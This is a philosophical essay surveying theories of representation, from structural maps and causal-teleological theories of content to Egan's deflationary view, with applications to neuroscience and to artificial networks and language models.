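Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate neural representations in the laboratory, and that these representations are therefore as real as neurons. Facchin agrees that structural representations should be observable if they are working parts of the brain, but argues that nobody has observed any. He uses Gładziejewski's four conditions for a structural representation: the state must resemble its target in structure, the resemblance must guide action, it must be able to guide action even when the target isn't affecting the state, and the system must be able to detect errors.

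The response of a single neuron fails the first requirement because it has no obvious parts that could correspond to the parts of, say, a tilted bar. Facchin thinks most neuroscientists would find it bizarre to suggest that the first spike stands for the bar's left end.

Maps on the cortex do have parts, but Facchin argues that their spatial layout doesn't guide action. He cites an experiment in which Hartmann and colleagues (2016) gave rats infrared sensors and connected them to the brain area for touch. In some rats the front sensor fed the part that responds to the head, and in others the connections didn't follow the body's layout. All the rats learned to tell infrared lights apart with a high rate of success, but those with the matching layout learned faster. Facchin sees no reason why resemblance should matter only during learning, but it easily could if a good layout gave learning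 a better starting point. As he acknowledges, the experiment also changed which sensors fed which neurons, so it wasn't a clean test of layout.

Place cells are a harder case for Facchin because changing which cells activate each other would change how the brain processes its inputs. He objects that place cells also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events. A cell that responds to many things breaks the one-to-one pairing, like a dot on a map that stands for both Paris and Rome. He thinks such mixing is normal in the brain and may even be useful. In the motor cortex, the number of sites that represent more than one limb increases during early development, while control of movement improves.

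Defenders can say that maps tolerate some mistakes. Facchin accepts this but denies that a map can be wrong nearly everywhere. A better reply is that a cell need not stand for everything that makes it fire. If activity in cell 5 leads the rat to the food whenever it plans a route, the cell's response to some smell on another occasion doesn't make the plan fail. Facchin answers that researchers identified the pairing between cells and places from what makes the cells fire, so anyone who distrusts that method must admit that no one has observed the pairing. That's a fair point about the current evidence, but Facchin also claims that these kinds of activity can't qualify even in principle, and mixed responses don't establish that.

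Similarity matrices raise a different difficulty because they compare responses that a brain region can't produce at the same time. Facchin concludes that the responses can't be parts of a single map, and he adds that the matrix itself exists in researchers' calculations, not in the brain. Shea's definition avoids the timing problem by allowing a *collection* of representations, in which relations among the members represent relations among their targets. Facchin replies that a collection of states from different times is an abstract set, and that only concrete things can be parts of a mechanism.

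In his later paper on the four kinds of structural representation, Facchin grants that his argument applies only to structural maps. Defenders could turn to simulations, in which the matching states are supposed to occur one after another. Preplay looks much more like a simulation than a printed map. He warns that this change would be somewhat painful, because the idea of simulation comes from the older view of the mind as a symbol-processing computer, which many of these defenders reject.

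The distinction also matters for artificial networks. A similarity matrix for an image classifier compares states from separate runs, so the states for a dog and a cat never exist at the same time. Facchin accepts that the states of simple classifiers, taken together, are structured like the things they classify, but points out that these networks only label inputs and don't simulate anything. If relations among such states affect what the network does, they must do so through the weights that every run shares. A language model differs in that it holds states for many words of a prompt at the same time.

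### Whether resemblance makes something a representation

Artiga accepts that structural correspondences can help a system succeed, but he doubts that exploiting one makes a mechanism a clear case of representation. He argues this by working through five definitions, each stricter than the last.

| What the definition adds | A mechanism that qualifies |
|---|---|
| A correspondence explains how the system uses its individual states | A cell in a cricket's ear that fires when it picks up a bat's ultrasound |
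| The system also uses the relations among its states | A bee's learned association between yellow and nectar |
| Some component is sensitive to those relations | Neurons that fire in step when they respond to features of the same object |
| The system performs varied mathematical operations on its states | An animal that finds food by comparing a remembered view with what it sees now |
| The system can work offline | A rat that plans a route |

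A system can use a relation with very little internal structure. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink, so that the local bees learn to associate pink with nectar. Their association works until the paint disappears, while bees near a field of sunflowers can go on relying on yellow. The sunflower bees do better because their internal link between yellow and nectar matches a lasting link in the world. Yet such an association may consist of only two connected detectors.

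The weaker definitions therefore include mechanisms that structuralists wanted to exclude, possibly even simple detectors. The stricter ones exclude them, but Artiga suspects that the extra conditions, rather than the correspondence, then explain why something is a representation. A cricket's cell and a rat's map both depend on a correspondence, but only the map is a clear case of representation, so some other feature of the map probably explains why it is one. Offline use is a good candidate, since it is hard to explain how an animal deals with absent places unless something inside it stands for them. Artiga presents this as an inference to the best explanation, which could be wrong.

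He also doubts that the extra conditions belong together. A body clock can keep time for days without light, so it works offline, but it only detects the time of day. When neurons fire in step, other components respond to the relation between them, but that relation only indicates that two features belong to the same object. If these properties regularly occur apart, a category that requires all of them may not pick out a real kind.

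The rewired map partly supports Artiga's suspicion about offline use. A rat that plans with this map is still planning, and still seems to represent a maze, though wrongly. The match between relations in the map and relations in the maze explains why a plan works, but it doesn't explain why the rat has a representation at all.

It is also unclear how closely the states themselves must resemble the maze for a plan to succeed. A computer could find the rat's route by searching a stored list with the entries 1–2, 2–5, 1–3, 3–4 and 4–5. The numerals are arbitrary, and any other five symbols would work equally well. But "occurs in the same entry as" mirrors "has a passage to", and the program depends on that match. If this counts as structural resemblance, then a system can exploit the structure of a maze even if the distances among its states are unrelated to it, in which case a similarity matrix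 of the five symbols would not reveal the maze's layout.

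## The view that a state represents what it responds to

Cell 5 in the rat's map stands for the junction with the food because of what makes the cell fire and what its activity leads the rat to do. Many philosophers think a theory of representation needs only such facts. On their view, a state can represent a thing without resembling it if the state responds to the thing in the right way or helps the system deal with it successfully.

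The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces much of the interest in this view to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, and illustrates it with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks as much like Trudy as Judy, but it is a photograph of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera.

In the crudest version, a state represents Fs if it is always caused by Fs. The usual test case is the frog, whose retina has cells that fire when something small, dark and moving crosses its view. The frog then snaps at the thing, which is usually a fly. Lettvin and colleagues described these cells in 1959. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, notes that they called the cells bug detectors, even though their own experiments showed that the cells respond most strongly to small dark moving dots.

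Suppose such a cell fires 100 times in a summer, 90 times because of flies and 10 times because an experimenter flicks a pellet past the frog. Flies didn't cause all the firings, so on the crude theory the cell can't represent flies. "Fly or pellet" fits all 100 cases, but if the cell represents that, the frog has never made a mistake. The theory would add any other cause of firing to the content in the same way, so the cell could never misrepresent anything. Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the *disjunction problem*.

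Counting only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, excludes a fox that someone mistakes for a dog in fog. But it doesn't explain why the internal state is about the dog and not the image the dog produces on the retina, because even in perfect light that image causes the state just as reliably as the dog does.

The main theories try to improve on this view. Dretske, Fodor and Neander look at what causes a state, while Millikan looks at its effects and what must be true for them to succeed. Similarly, some methods for interpreting artificial networks label a unit by the inputs that activate it, and others by its effect on the output.

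### Theories that look at causes

Fred Dretske starts from a strict notion of *indication*. A state R indicates a condition C if C holds and

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

given certain background conditions. In the summer with the pellets, the probability of a fly given that the cell fires is only 0.9, so the cell doesn't indicate flies.

A state can't indicate something that isn't the case, so indication alone can't account for error. Dretske therefore proposes that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things can fail to perform their functions, as a damaged heart does. Suppose the cell came to control the frog's tongue because, in a world without pellets, its firing guaranteed a fly. Its function is then to indicate flies, and if it later fires at a pellet, it misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

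Dretske himself found a difficulty with this in some ocean bacteria. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with magnetic north and so direct them down to the oxygen-free sediment where they can live. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This looks like a natural case of misrepresentation, but we could equally say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly. The frog raises the same difficulty, since the cell indicates flies only by indicating small dark moving things.

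In 1986 Dretske concluded that a state has a definite distal content only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. A frog with one fixed way of detecting flies would therefore have no state with definite distal content about flies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), he seems to have dropped this as a general requirement by 1988. That reopens the question of how inborn senses can represent anything beyond the stimulus nearest to them.

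Fodor tried to explain meaning without appealing to functions. His theory, published in 1987 and refined in 1990, relies on *asymmetric dependence*. A state means F if Fs reliably cause it, and if other things cause it only because Fs do. Foxes sometimes make people think "dog", but only because dogs do and foxes look like dogs. If dogs stopped producing the thought, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped producing it, perhaps because people learned to tell the difference, dogs would still produce it.

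In the frog's case, this favours the view that the cell represents small dark moving things. If such things stopped making the cell fire, flies would no longer do so either. But if flies were large and pale, they would not make the cell fire, while pellets still would. The link between flies and the cell depends on the link between small dark moving things and the cell, not the other way round, so the frog makes no mistake when its cell fires at a pellet.

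However, the same reasoning can be used to argue that the cell represents a pattern on the retina. A dark moving thing makes the cell fire only by casting that pattern, and the pattern would make it fire even if nothing dark were there. Fodor answered that people can recognise a dog from an open-ended variety of retinal patterns, so no particular pattern can be what their thought is about. This answer helps less with a frog's detector, which responds to far fewer patterns. The theory also has trouble with electrodes. An electrode could make the cell fire in a frog that no longer responded to anything it saw, so the electrode's effect doesn't depend on the effect of dark moving things, but nobody wants to say that the cell is partly about electrodes.

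Karen Neander goes back to functions, but of a different kind. On her theory, a sensory state represents C if natural selection favoured the system for producing that state in response to C. A system responds to something when that thing causes a change in it. A frog's visual system isn't sensitive to whether a thing is nutritious or belongs to the biological order of flies, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. So the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving.

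On Neander's theory, a frog's state again does not misrepresent a pellet, but it can misrepresent other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes frogs that, after damage to a brain region called the thalamus, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Their states misrepresent on this theory because the system's function is to produce those states in response to small things.

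Neander's second clause is meant to rule out the pattern of light on the retina as the content. Selection favoured responding to patterns of light *as a means* of responding to objects, and not the other way round, so the content is the object. This looks right for the frog, although critics such as Price and Artiga have asked whether the clause is consistent with the rest of her theory.

Neander's functions are causal. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, contrasts her theory with probabilistic versions, on which a state represents F if it has the function of varying with F. The two kinds of theory can assign different contents to the same state. For example, some visual cues to distance are correlated with how far away an object is, but the distance doesn't cause them. Ganson has argued that Neander's theory can't explain how a state based on such cues represents distance.

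### Theories that look at effects

Ruth Millikan treats a representation as a message between a *producer* and a *consumer* that natural selection or learning has fitted to each other. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue is the consumer. The state represents whatever must be true for the consumer to do its job in the normal way. The normal way, which need not be the usual one, is how the job got done on the past occasions that explain why such consumers still exist.

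The frog's tongue mechanism exists because it fed the frog's ancestors. It fed them when the cell fired and food was there, so the state means "food here now". If the cell fires at a pellet, the state is in error, because snapping at a pellet doesn't feed the frog. The state doesn't represent the retinal image, because retinal images didn't feed the frog's ancestors.

This theory doesn't require the state to be reliable. Suppose only 10 of the 100 firings had been due to food. If those 10 meals were enough to keep frogs alive, and the other 90 snaps did them little harm, the state would still mean food, even though most firings would be false. Beavers that slap the water with their tails to warn of danger could likewise give many false alarms without changing what the signal means.

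Vervet monkey alarm calls show how the effects of signals can distinguish their contents. *Teleosemantics* cites a classic study in which monkeys ran into trees when they heard a leopard alarm, looked up for an eagle alarm, and looked down for a snake alarm. The truth condition of each call is the situation in which the response would help the monkey survive, regardless of how the call sounds.

Millikan's critics say that her theory makes contents too specific. The frog's ancestors didn't benefit from eating infected flies, or flies with a crow nearby, so perhaps the state means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that for the state to mean this, the eye would need to have the function of producing states that match that condition, and nothing that reaches the eye carries that information. The reply is reasonable, but it makes content depend partly on causes again, because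 what the producer can detect now limits what the state can mean.

Paul Pietroski raises a different worry with his story of the kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet the kimu would run towards a red flag even if someone planted it among the snorf.

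Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, red. Millikan accepts the odd result and replies that a state can represent properties other than those that cause it. A tortoise can't see that something is nutritious, so if states could represent only their causes, it would be hard to explain how a tortoise could represent anything as food.

| Theory | What fixes the content | What the frog's state is about | Is snapping at a pellet an error? |
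|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What the state has the function of indicating | A fly, or equally a small dark moving thing | Only if the content is "fly" |
| Fodor | The cause on which the other causes depend | A small dark moving thing | No |
| Neander | What the system has the function of responding to | A small dark moving thing | No |
| Millikan | What had to hold for the consumer to succeed in the normal way | Food | Yes |

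Fodor used the frog to argue that functions can't settle what a state represents. If every fly in the pond is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly, detecting either was equally useful, so selection gives us no reason to choose between them. Neander and Millikan each offer a way to choose, but they reach different answers. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* counts this indeterminacy among the most important objections that naturalistic theories have not answered satisfactorily. Some philosophers combine the candidates. Nicholas Agar, for example, thinks the state means "small, dark, moving frog food". Others, such as Bergman, think a frog's states are vague but human beliefs needn't be.

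Neander and Millikan may also be explaining different things. To explain how the frog's visual system works, a scientist needs to know which visible features it picks out. Neander argues that, according to mainstream theories of vision, the visual system represents such features first, and deeper properties like food value only later, if at all. But an explanation of why snapping was worth the effort has to mention food.

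### Training in place of evolution

Artificial networks don't evolve biologically, so, as Landau and Keren point out, any theory that bases content on evolutionary history alone will be hard to apply to large language models. But most of these theories don't rely on evolution alone. Dretske and Millikan both accept that learning can create functions. Justin Garson argues that selection can occur without reproduction if some items persist while others disappear, as happens with connections between neurons.

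Training looks like a good substitute for natural selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats it as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss, a measure of the network's errors during training. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in the direction that lowers the loss, but this difference doesn't seem to matter much for functions. The theories require that a part exist because of what it does, and a weight meets that condition fairly directly, since training moved it to its present value because doing so reduced errors.

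The frog's ambiguity arises here too. Suppose that every training photograph of a dog shows grass and no other training photograph does. Training produces a unit that responds to grass and raises the network's score for "dog". Someone then shows the network an empty lawn. On a theory like Neander's, the unit accurately represents grass, and the mistake happens later, when the network treats grass as a sign of a dog. On a theory like Millikan's, the unit represents a dog, because a dog had to be present for the label to be right in training, so the unit itself is in error. Both descriptions fit every measurement of what the unit does.

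With language models it is less clear that training creates functions that involve the world at all. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, and the loss compares its prediction only with the token that came next in the text. If most of the training text named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model would do better by predicting "Sydney". So pre-training penalises a false continuation only when it is also improbable. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model further with feedback on its answers, can penalise a false answer because it is false.

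Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar distinction, according to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). They doubt that ordinary pre-training connects a model to the world in the right way, but think that fine-tuning may, because people then ask the model to make its outputs match the world. They suggest a possible exception, that a model might learn the rules of a game in pre-training if the text contains enough records of play. This seems right on a theory like Millikan's. If a model predicts the next move by keeping track of the pieces, then their position helps explain why its predictions were good, even though the loss does not include it. The same could be true of other facts that text depends on, so the difference between the two stages is probably less sharp than it seems.

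These theories make content depend on history, which leads to a famous objection. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by accident and form an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, would talk just as Davidson did, but he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so on the standard theories his states have no content. Defenders such as Millikan and Neander answer that our intuitions about so strange a case are mistaken. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first.

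If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model, the two networks would have the same activation vectors for every input and react identically to every intervention. But if what a state represents depends on its history, only the trained network would represent anything. Finding out what a network's states are about would then require examining its training as well as the network itself. Bence Nanay avoids this problem by making functions depend on what *would* help an organism, whatever its past. The equivalent for a network would be what would help it do its task, but then someone has to specify the task.

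### Ramsey's challenge

A theory can specify what a state would be about if it were a representation without showing that it is one. This is William Ramsey's central complaint in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Suppose a biologist claims that a structure in the body is a pump but, when asked how it works, explains only that it absorbs a chemical. Ramsey's verdict, which Tonneau repeats in *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), is that the biologist has described a sponge. Ramsey thinks anyone who calls something a representation must likewise show that it does the job of one. He calls this the *job description challenge*.

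Ramsey argues that a detector does not represent something just by responding to it. An automatic tap has an infrared sensor that responds to hands and turns on the water. The handle of an ordinary tap also turns on the water, and nobody thinks the handle represents anything. The sensor is likewise a trigger, and we can understand everything it does without saying that it represents anything.

Ramsey thinks a state that responds to something doesn't necessarily represent it, even if responding is the state's function. A gun's firing pin is there because it responds to the trigger, but it doesn't represent the trigger. Similarly, a gardener might plant a tree where it will give shade in the afternoon. The tree is there because the length of its shadow depends on the sun's position, but the gardener uses the shadow to keep cool, not to find out where the sun is. Since Ramsey thinks most states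 in neural networks are detectors, he concludes that research on these networks has moved back towards behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour without mental representations.

Morgan replies that the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if being a useful detector isn't enough to make something a representation, a detector might still be a representation for some further reason. Fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help them avoid heat. These neurons can also give the flies information about where the heat is, just as people who use a weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella still get information about the rain from it.

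He also thinks Ramsey overlooks part of Dretske's theory. Dretske requires the state to control behaviour whose success depends on the thing the state indicates. The gardener stays cool whether or not she does anything about the sun's position, so the shadow does not meet this requirement. The frog's cell does, because a snap succeeds only if there is something to catch.

This deals with the shadow better than with the firing pin, which helps the gun fire when, and only when, someone pulls the trigger. Shea's theory is somewhat more demanding, since the system must produce its result in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. But a plant that closes its flowers in response to either cold or darkness would meet this part of the definition. Ramsey seems right that talk of content adds little to the explanation of a single fixed link between a stimulus and a response. Such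 talk explains more when many different inputs lead to one state and the state can lead to many different actions, because the only thing those inputs and actions have in common may then be the thing in the world that the state is about.

### Whether a detector already mirrors structure

Ramsey exempts structural representations, such as maps and models, from his criticism because he thinks they really stand in for things. Morgan argues that Ramsey can't exempt them, because detectors and structural representations are the same thing.

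Morgan's argument starts from the bimetal strip in a thermostat. Its two metals expand by different amounts when they warm up, so the strip bends and switches a furnace on or off. Ramsey himself uses the strip as an example of a detector. But it bends further the warmer it gets, so relations among its possible shapes match relations among temperatures, as in any measuring instrument. Maley, who holds that structural representations are just analog representations, likewise treats the liquid thermometer as a typical analog device, though a one-dimensional one.

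Morgan argues that even simple on-off detectors correspond structurally to what they detect, because a correspondence can be coarse. A car's oil light has fewer states than its fuel gauge, but both are measuring instruments. He also thinks the best account of structural representation is that of the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, which requires a structural match that is sustained by causal links to the target and guides behaviour towards it. Morgan thinks any reliable detector meets the matching requirement, and without that requirement Gallistel's account is very close to Dretske's.

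Morgan's best example is the body clock, which both Gallistel and Dretske count as a representation. It runs on a cycle of about 24 hours, daylight keeps it in step with the sun, and the organism relies on it to do things at the right time. The Somalian cavefish, which has lived without sunlight for millions of years, has a leftover clock with a 47-hour cycle. This clock doesn't respond to anything in the environment that it helps the fish deal with, so it fails both definitions at once. Plants have body clocks too, and Morgan concludes that structural representations, even if they are real, are not distinctively mental.

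Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept that the strip's shapes mirror temperatures but deny that the thermostat needs them to. If the strip were altered so that its shape at 33° was closer to its shape at 17° than to its shape at 34°, the thermostat could still work, as long as 33° produced its own particular shape and that shape put the furnace into the right state. A map, by contrast, gives bad results when the relations between its parts are wrong.

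Whether they are right depends on how the furnace reads the strip. Suppose the furnace should run at 10° and 20° and stay off at 30° and 40°. With the mercury column from the first section, a single cut-off is enough, because the furnace can run whenever the height is below 2.5. With the scrambled code from that section, the furnace should be on at 1, off at 4, on at 7 and off at 9, so the best single cut-off gets only three of the four temperatures right. A table with an entry for each state gets all four right.

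An ordinary thermostat has a single contact that closes when the strip bends far enough, so it relies on the order of the strip's shapes. Scrambling the shapes would break it unless someone also replaced the contact with something like a table. Morgan is therefore right about ordinary thermostats, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski are right that a detector as such needn't mirror anything. The scrambled code with its table could still meet Dretske's definition.

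The oil light is a weaker case for Morgan. There are 24 ways to assign four states to four temperatures, and only two of them keep the temperatures in order, one rising and one falling. With two states and two conditions, there are only two ways, and both keep the order. Any detector that tells the two conditions apart will therefore match their order, so the match adds nothing to the fact that it tells them apart.

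Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's requirement of internal control also rules out the thermostat, because its surroundings determine what it does. They imagine a system with no senses that gets by because its internal processes happen to unfold in step with the world. Since it detects nothing, only the resemblance explains its success. They admit that such a system would soon drift out of step, and they expect real systems to combine a model with detectors that correct it. The body clock is a simple example, since it runs by itself and daylight resets it.

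Marco Facchin argues in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that some detectors satisfy even the most demanding account of structural representation. He agrees with Ramsey that detectors are only causal go-betweens, not representations, so he concludes that satisfying that account isn't enough to make something a representation.

Several of the theories in this section use both relations. Neander's account of sensory states also requires second-order similarity. Millikan holds that a whole set of signals must map systematically onto a set of conditions. For example, when a honeybee dances to direct other bees to nectar, the direction and length of its run vary with the direction and distance of the flowers, and the other bees fly accordingly. Shea allows a system to exploit either a correlation or a structural correspondence, so on his theory a network could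 use one for some of its states and the other for the rest.

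## The view that content is a researcher's description

Followers of Neander think the frog's cell represents a small dark moving thing, and followers of Millikan think it represents food, though they can agree on everything the cell does. The philosopher Frances Egan thinks no further fact about the frog would settle the matter. She defends this view most fully in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, and she reduces the view to three claims in her Brains Blog precis of the book. First, calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. Second, the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. Third, people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

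### One computation, several descriptions

Egan separates the *theory proper* from a *gloss*, an informal description. For a part of the brain, the theory proper specifies the mathematical function that the mechanism computes, how it computes it, and the facts about the normal environment that explain why computing this function accomplishes the task. Descriptions of what the mechanism's states are about belong to the gloss.

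Egan's simplest example is a device that adds. Suppose $p(a)$ is the physical state that we pair with the number $a$. The device adds if, whenever it receives $p(a)$ and $p(b)$, it goes into $p(a+b)$. The states can be as arbitrary as the scrambled temperature code, as long as the transitions follow this rule. So her account requires a structural match between a device's transitions and a mathematical function, but not between its states and the world. She calls the numbers the states' *mathematical content*.

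A more realistic example comes from David Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage of visual processing smooths the light intensities in an image and then computes how abruptly they change. In one dimension, and without the smoothing, the output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = x_{i-1} - 2x_i + x_{i+1}$$

For the inputs 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, the outputs at the four inner positions are 0, 6, −6 and 0. The change of sign marks the jump between the third and fourth inputs. If the inputs are brightnesses along a line in an image, a researcher will probably say that this output represents an edge. If the same mechanism received the loudness of a sound at six successive moments, the researcher would say that the output represents the start of a noise. The mechanism would compute the same function in both cases, and only its surroundings and the researcher's description would differ.

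The gloss can also vary when the surroundings stay the same. In Egan's view, a theorist may describe the frog's state as meaning "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether the aim is to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival, or the way it catches prey. Hill (2026), in *Deflating Mental Representations*, describes how Egan uses this against Neander, who argues that a toad's state represents a moving worm-shaped object because toads will eat anything of that kind, nutritious or not. Egan replies that this is a good reason to choose that description if the aim is to describe the causal process, but that a biologist who wants to know how toads survive has an equally good reason to choose "nutrient".

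Glosses are useful because they connect a mechanism with the ability that researchers want to explain, such as knowing where an object is. They also let researchers sort the mechanism's responses into accurate ones and mistakes. If Marr's mechanism responds to the border of a shadow, it has still computed its function correctly. It has made a mistake only if we describe its output as representing the edge of an object.

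Egan thinks the vehicles of representation are real, so she doesn't regard representations as fictions. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, explains Egan's position through an analogy with measurement. Saying that an object has a temperature of 20°C places its temperature on a scale, but doesn't imply that a number is one of the object's properties.

### What the critics dispute

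Hill found the book illuminating but its main claims unpersuasive. He notes that everyone in the debate admits that no one has yet fully explained representation in naturalistic terms, that is, without relying on notions such as meaning or reference. Many defenders of mental representation think recent theories such as Neander's and Shea's are getting close, so part of the disagreement is about whether such theories will succeed.

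Orlandi argues that our inability to specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests. How the mechanism works, and the system and environment it works in, make some attributions much more plausible than others; nobody could sensibly say, for example, that the toad's state represents the full moon.

Egan can accept most of this. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, she says that relations between a state and things like stimuli belong to the theory proper, and calls those things "objective determinants of content". She denies only that they always determine it completely. The frog example supports her view, because several candidate contents fit every measurement of the cell. A realist could still say, as Bergman does, that the frog's state has vague content and that the vagueness is a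 fact about the frog.

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025), Johan Heemskerk agrees with Egan that content explains something only if scientists use it to distinguish one kind of state from another, and only if something other than their convenience determines it. He argues that some neuroscience meets these standards, and takes a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao as a test case. On his reading, what the cells can discriminate and what later processing can decode from them limit what the cells can be about. A change in their content would change what the system does or how it does it. These limits exclude contents that the system can't tell apart from others. They help less with two properties that always occur together, since no decoder could treat them differently, but Heemskerk asks only for content that is definite enough to explain something.

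Another objection concerns how researchers find vehicles. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies point out that experimenters look for activity that correlates with, say, a cue or a movement, and provisionally treat the activity as representing it. The experimenters then revise the content, the function and the vehicle together. For example, they may decide that the timing of a cell's spikes matters and not just their rate, or that the vehicle is a population of cells. Mace and Roskies conclude that content can't be outside the theory if it plays such a large part in identifying vehicles. They suspect that Egan will have to become a realist about content or give up realism about vehicles. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir similarly warns that if content helps determine which computation a system performs, and content is a gloss, then the computation is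 partly a gloss too.

Egan replies to Mace and Roskies that a provisional content can guide researchers to a discovery without being part of it. A theorist might begin by supposing that certain cells represent edges, work out exactly what makes them respond, and then change the label. She adds that theorists want their theories to hold even in environments where a particular gloss would not apply.

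This seems right about discovery, but Orlandi asks the harder question of why the mapping from physical states to a mathematical function succeeds at all. A realist would say it succeeds because the states really have content. For Marr's mechanism, Egan has a good answer that doesn't appeal to content. The mapping works because of how the cells affect one another, and the computation helps the animal because brightness often changes sharply where one object ends and another begins. Saying that the cells represent edges conveniently summarizes those facts. It's less obvious that a similar answer works for thoughts about Napoleon, which no stimulus in the room explains.

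### Loose uses of the word

In machine learning, almost any state can qualify as a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that the word no longer identifies a useful category, and cites Ramsey's remark that the representational theory of mind is becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". If every step between a network's input and its output is a representation, calling a state a representation doesn't help explain how it works. Yetman proposes stricter conditions for representation in language models.

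Using "representation" loosely does little harm until someone draws a conclusion that requires the strict meaning. The philosopher Rosa Cao makes this point in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, a podcast discussion hosted by Middlebrooks (2025). She accepts researchers using the word for states that have little to do with mental representation, and objects only when they switch between the two meanings and act as though they had explained something.

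Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers to find out how researchers apply the word "representation". They recruited respondents by email and online advertising, and 736 people completed the survey, some of whom were excluded from the analysis. Each respondent read four descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to images such as faces, then rated six statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The statements were that the activity represented the stimulus, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it, and processed it.

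A large majority in each field said that cognition involves representations. But when they considered a particular case, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented the stimulus. Their answers clustered around that average rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Both groups were more willing to say that the activity responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it.

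Respondents' willingness to say "represents" differed little between activity in a single neuron and activity in a whole brain area. Psychologists were more willing to say it when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, but neuroscientists showed no significant difference. Telling respondents that a wider network used the activity had no detectable effect on their willingness. In the last scenario, an area that responds to faces responded once to a house, and neuroscientists and psychologists were on average unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house.

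The fields share this uncertainty, and the results don't show that each has its own concept. In the first three scenarios, the choice among the six statements accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the answers, and the respondent's field for less than 0.5 per cent. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept may be too imprecise, and consider reforming or abandoning it. They later suggested that the imprecision might be useful, as it may be with "gene", which lets different kinds of biologists talk to each other.

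In a commentary with the same title, Richmond (2023) answers that a concept can have a legitimate role in science without dividing brain activity into representations and everything else. "Neither agree nor disagree" may also have been the sensible answer, because a short description of one area's response leaves out most of what Millikan or Shea would want to know before attributing content. But missing information probably isn't the whole explanation, since respondents didn't become more confident when they learned that a network used the activity.

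### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues, who include Richmond and Cao, describe three levels at which researchers work with internal states, rather than trying to settle on one definition. They consider none of the levels more correct than the others, because the levels serve different purposes.

At the level of *information*, a state represents anything it statistically depends on. Machine learning researchers can then ask, for instance, whether a layer keeps everything a task requires and discards the rest, without first arguing about whether its states are really representations. But a state can also end up with too many contents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a detail of some texture, so it represents all of them. Imagined scenes are also a problem,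 because it's unclear what in the world the state would depend on.

A state also cannot be wrong at this level. People wearing prism glasses that flip the image reach the wrong way, but their visual states carry as much information as before. A brain region that responds in the same way to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces represents "face or socket", much as the frog's cell represented "fly or pellet" on the crude causal theory.

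At the level of *usability*, researchers ask whether the information is relevant to the system's goals and whether the system could plausibly read its format. A response can therefore count as a mistake. If the region's task is to help identify people, its response to a socket is an error. The format can also produce errors. If only a curved boundary separates the states for faces from the states for sockets, even the best linear probe will misclassify some of them.

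The usability level also helps to explain what a series of layers achieves. If a scene $x$ affects a later state $r_2$ only through an earlier state $r_1$, then

$$I(x; r_2) \leq I(x; r_1)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one variable carries about the other. Further processing therefore can't add information about the scene, but it can make the information easier to use. Signals from the retina contain enough information to identify an object, though only a complicated decoder could extract it, and later visual areas put it into a form that a linear probe can read. The same is true of language models. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, even an untrained model almost surely has a different final state for every prompt, so training can't add information about the text, but it can change which facts about the text are easy to read.

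Whether information is usable depends on what the researcher assumes about the task and the decoder. Information about the texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant if the rat only has to follow the passages, but it matters if the rat could climb out to look for food elsewhere. A system may also not use information that is usable. Baker and colleagues cite an image classifier whose middle layers allow a linear probe to recover an object's pose, although the network was trained only to name the object's category. A result like this shows how a network could use the information, but not that it does.

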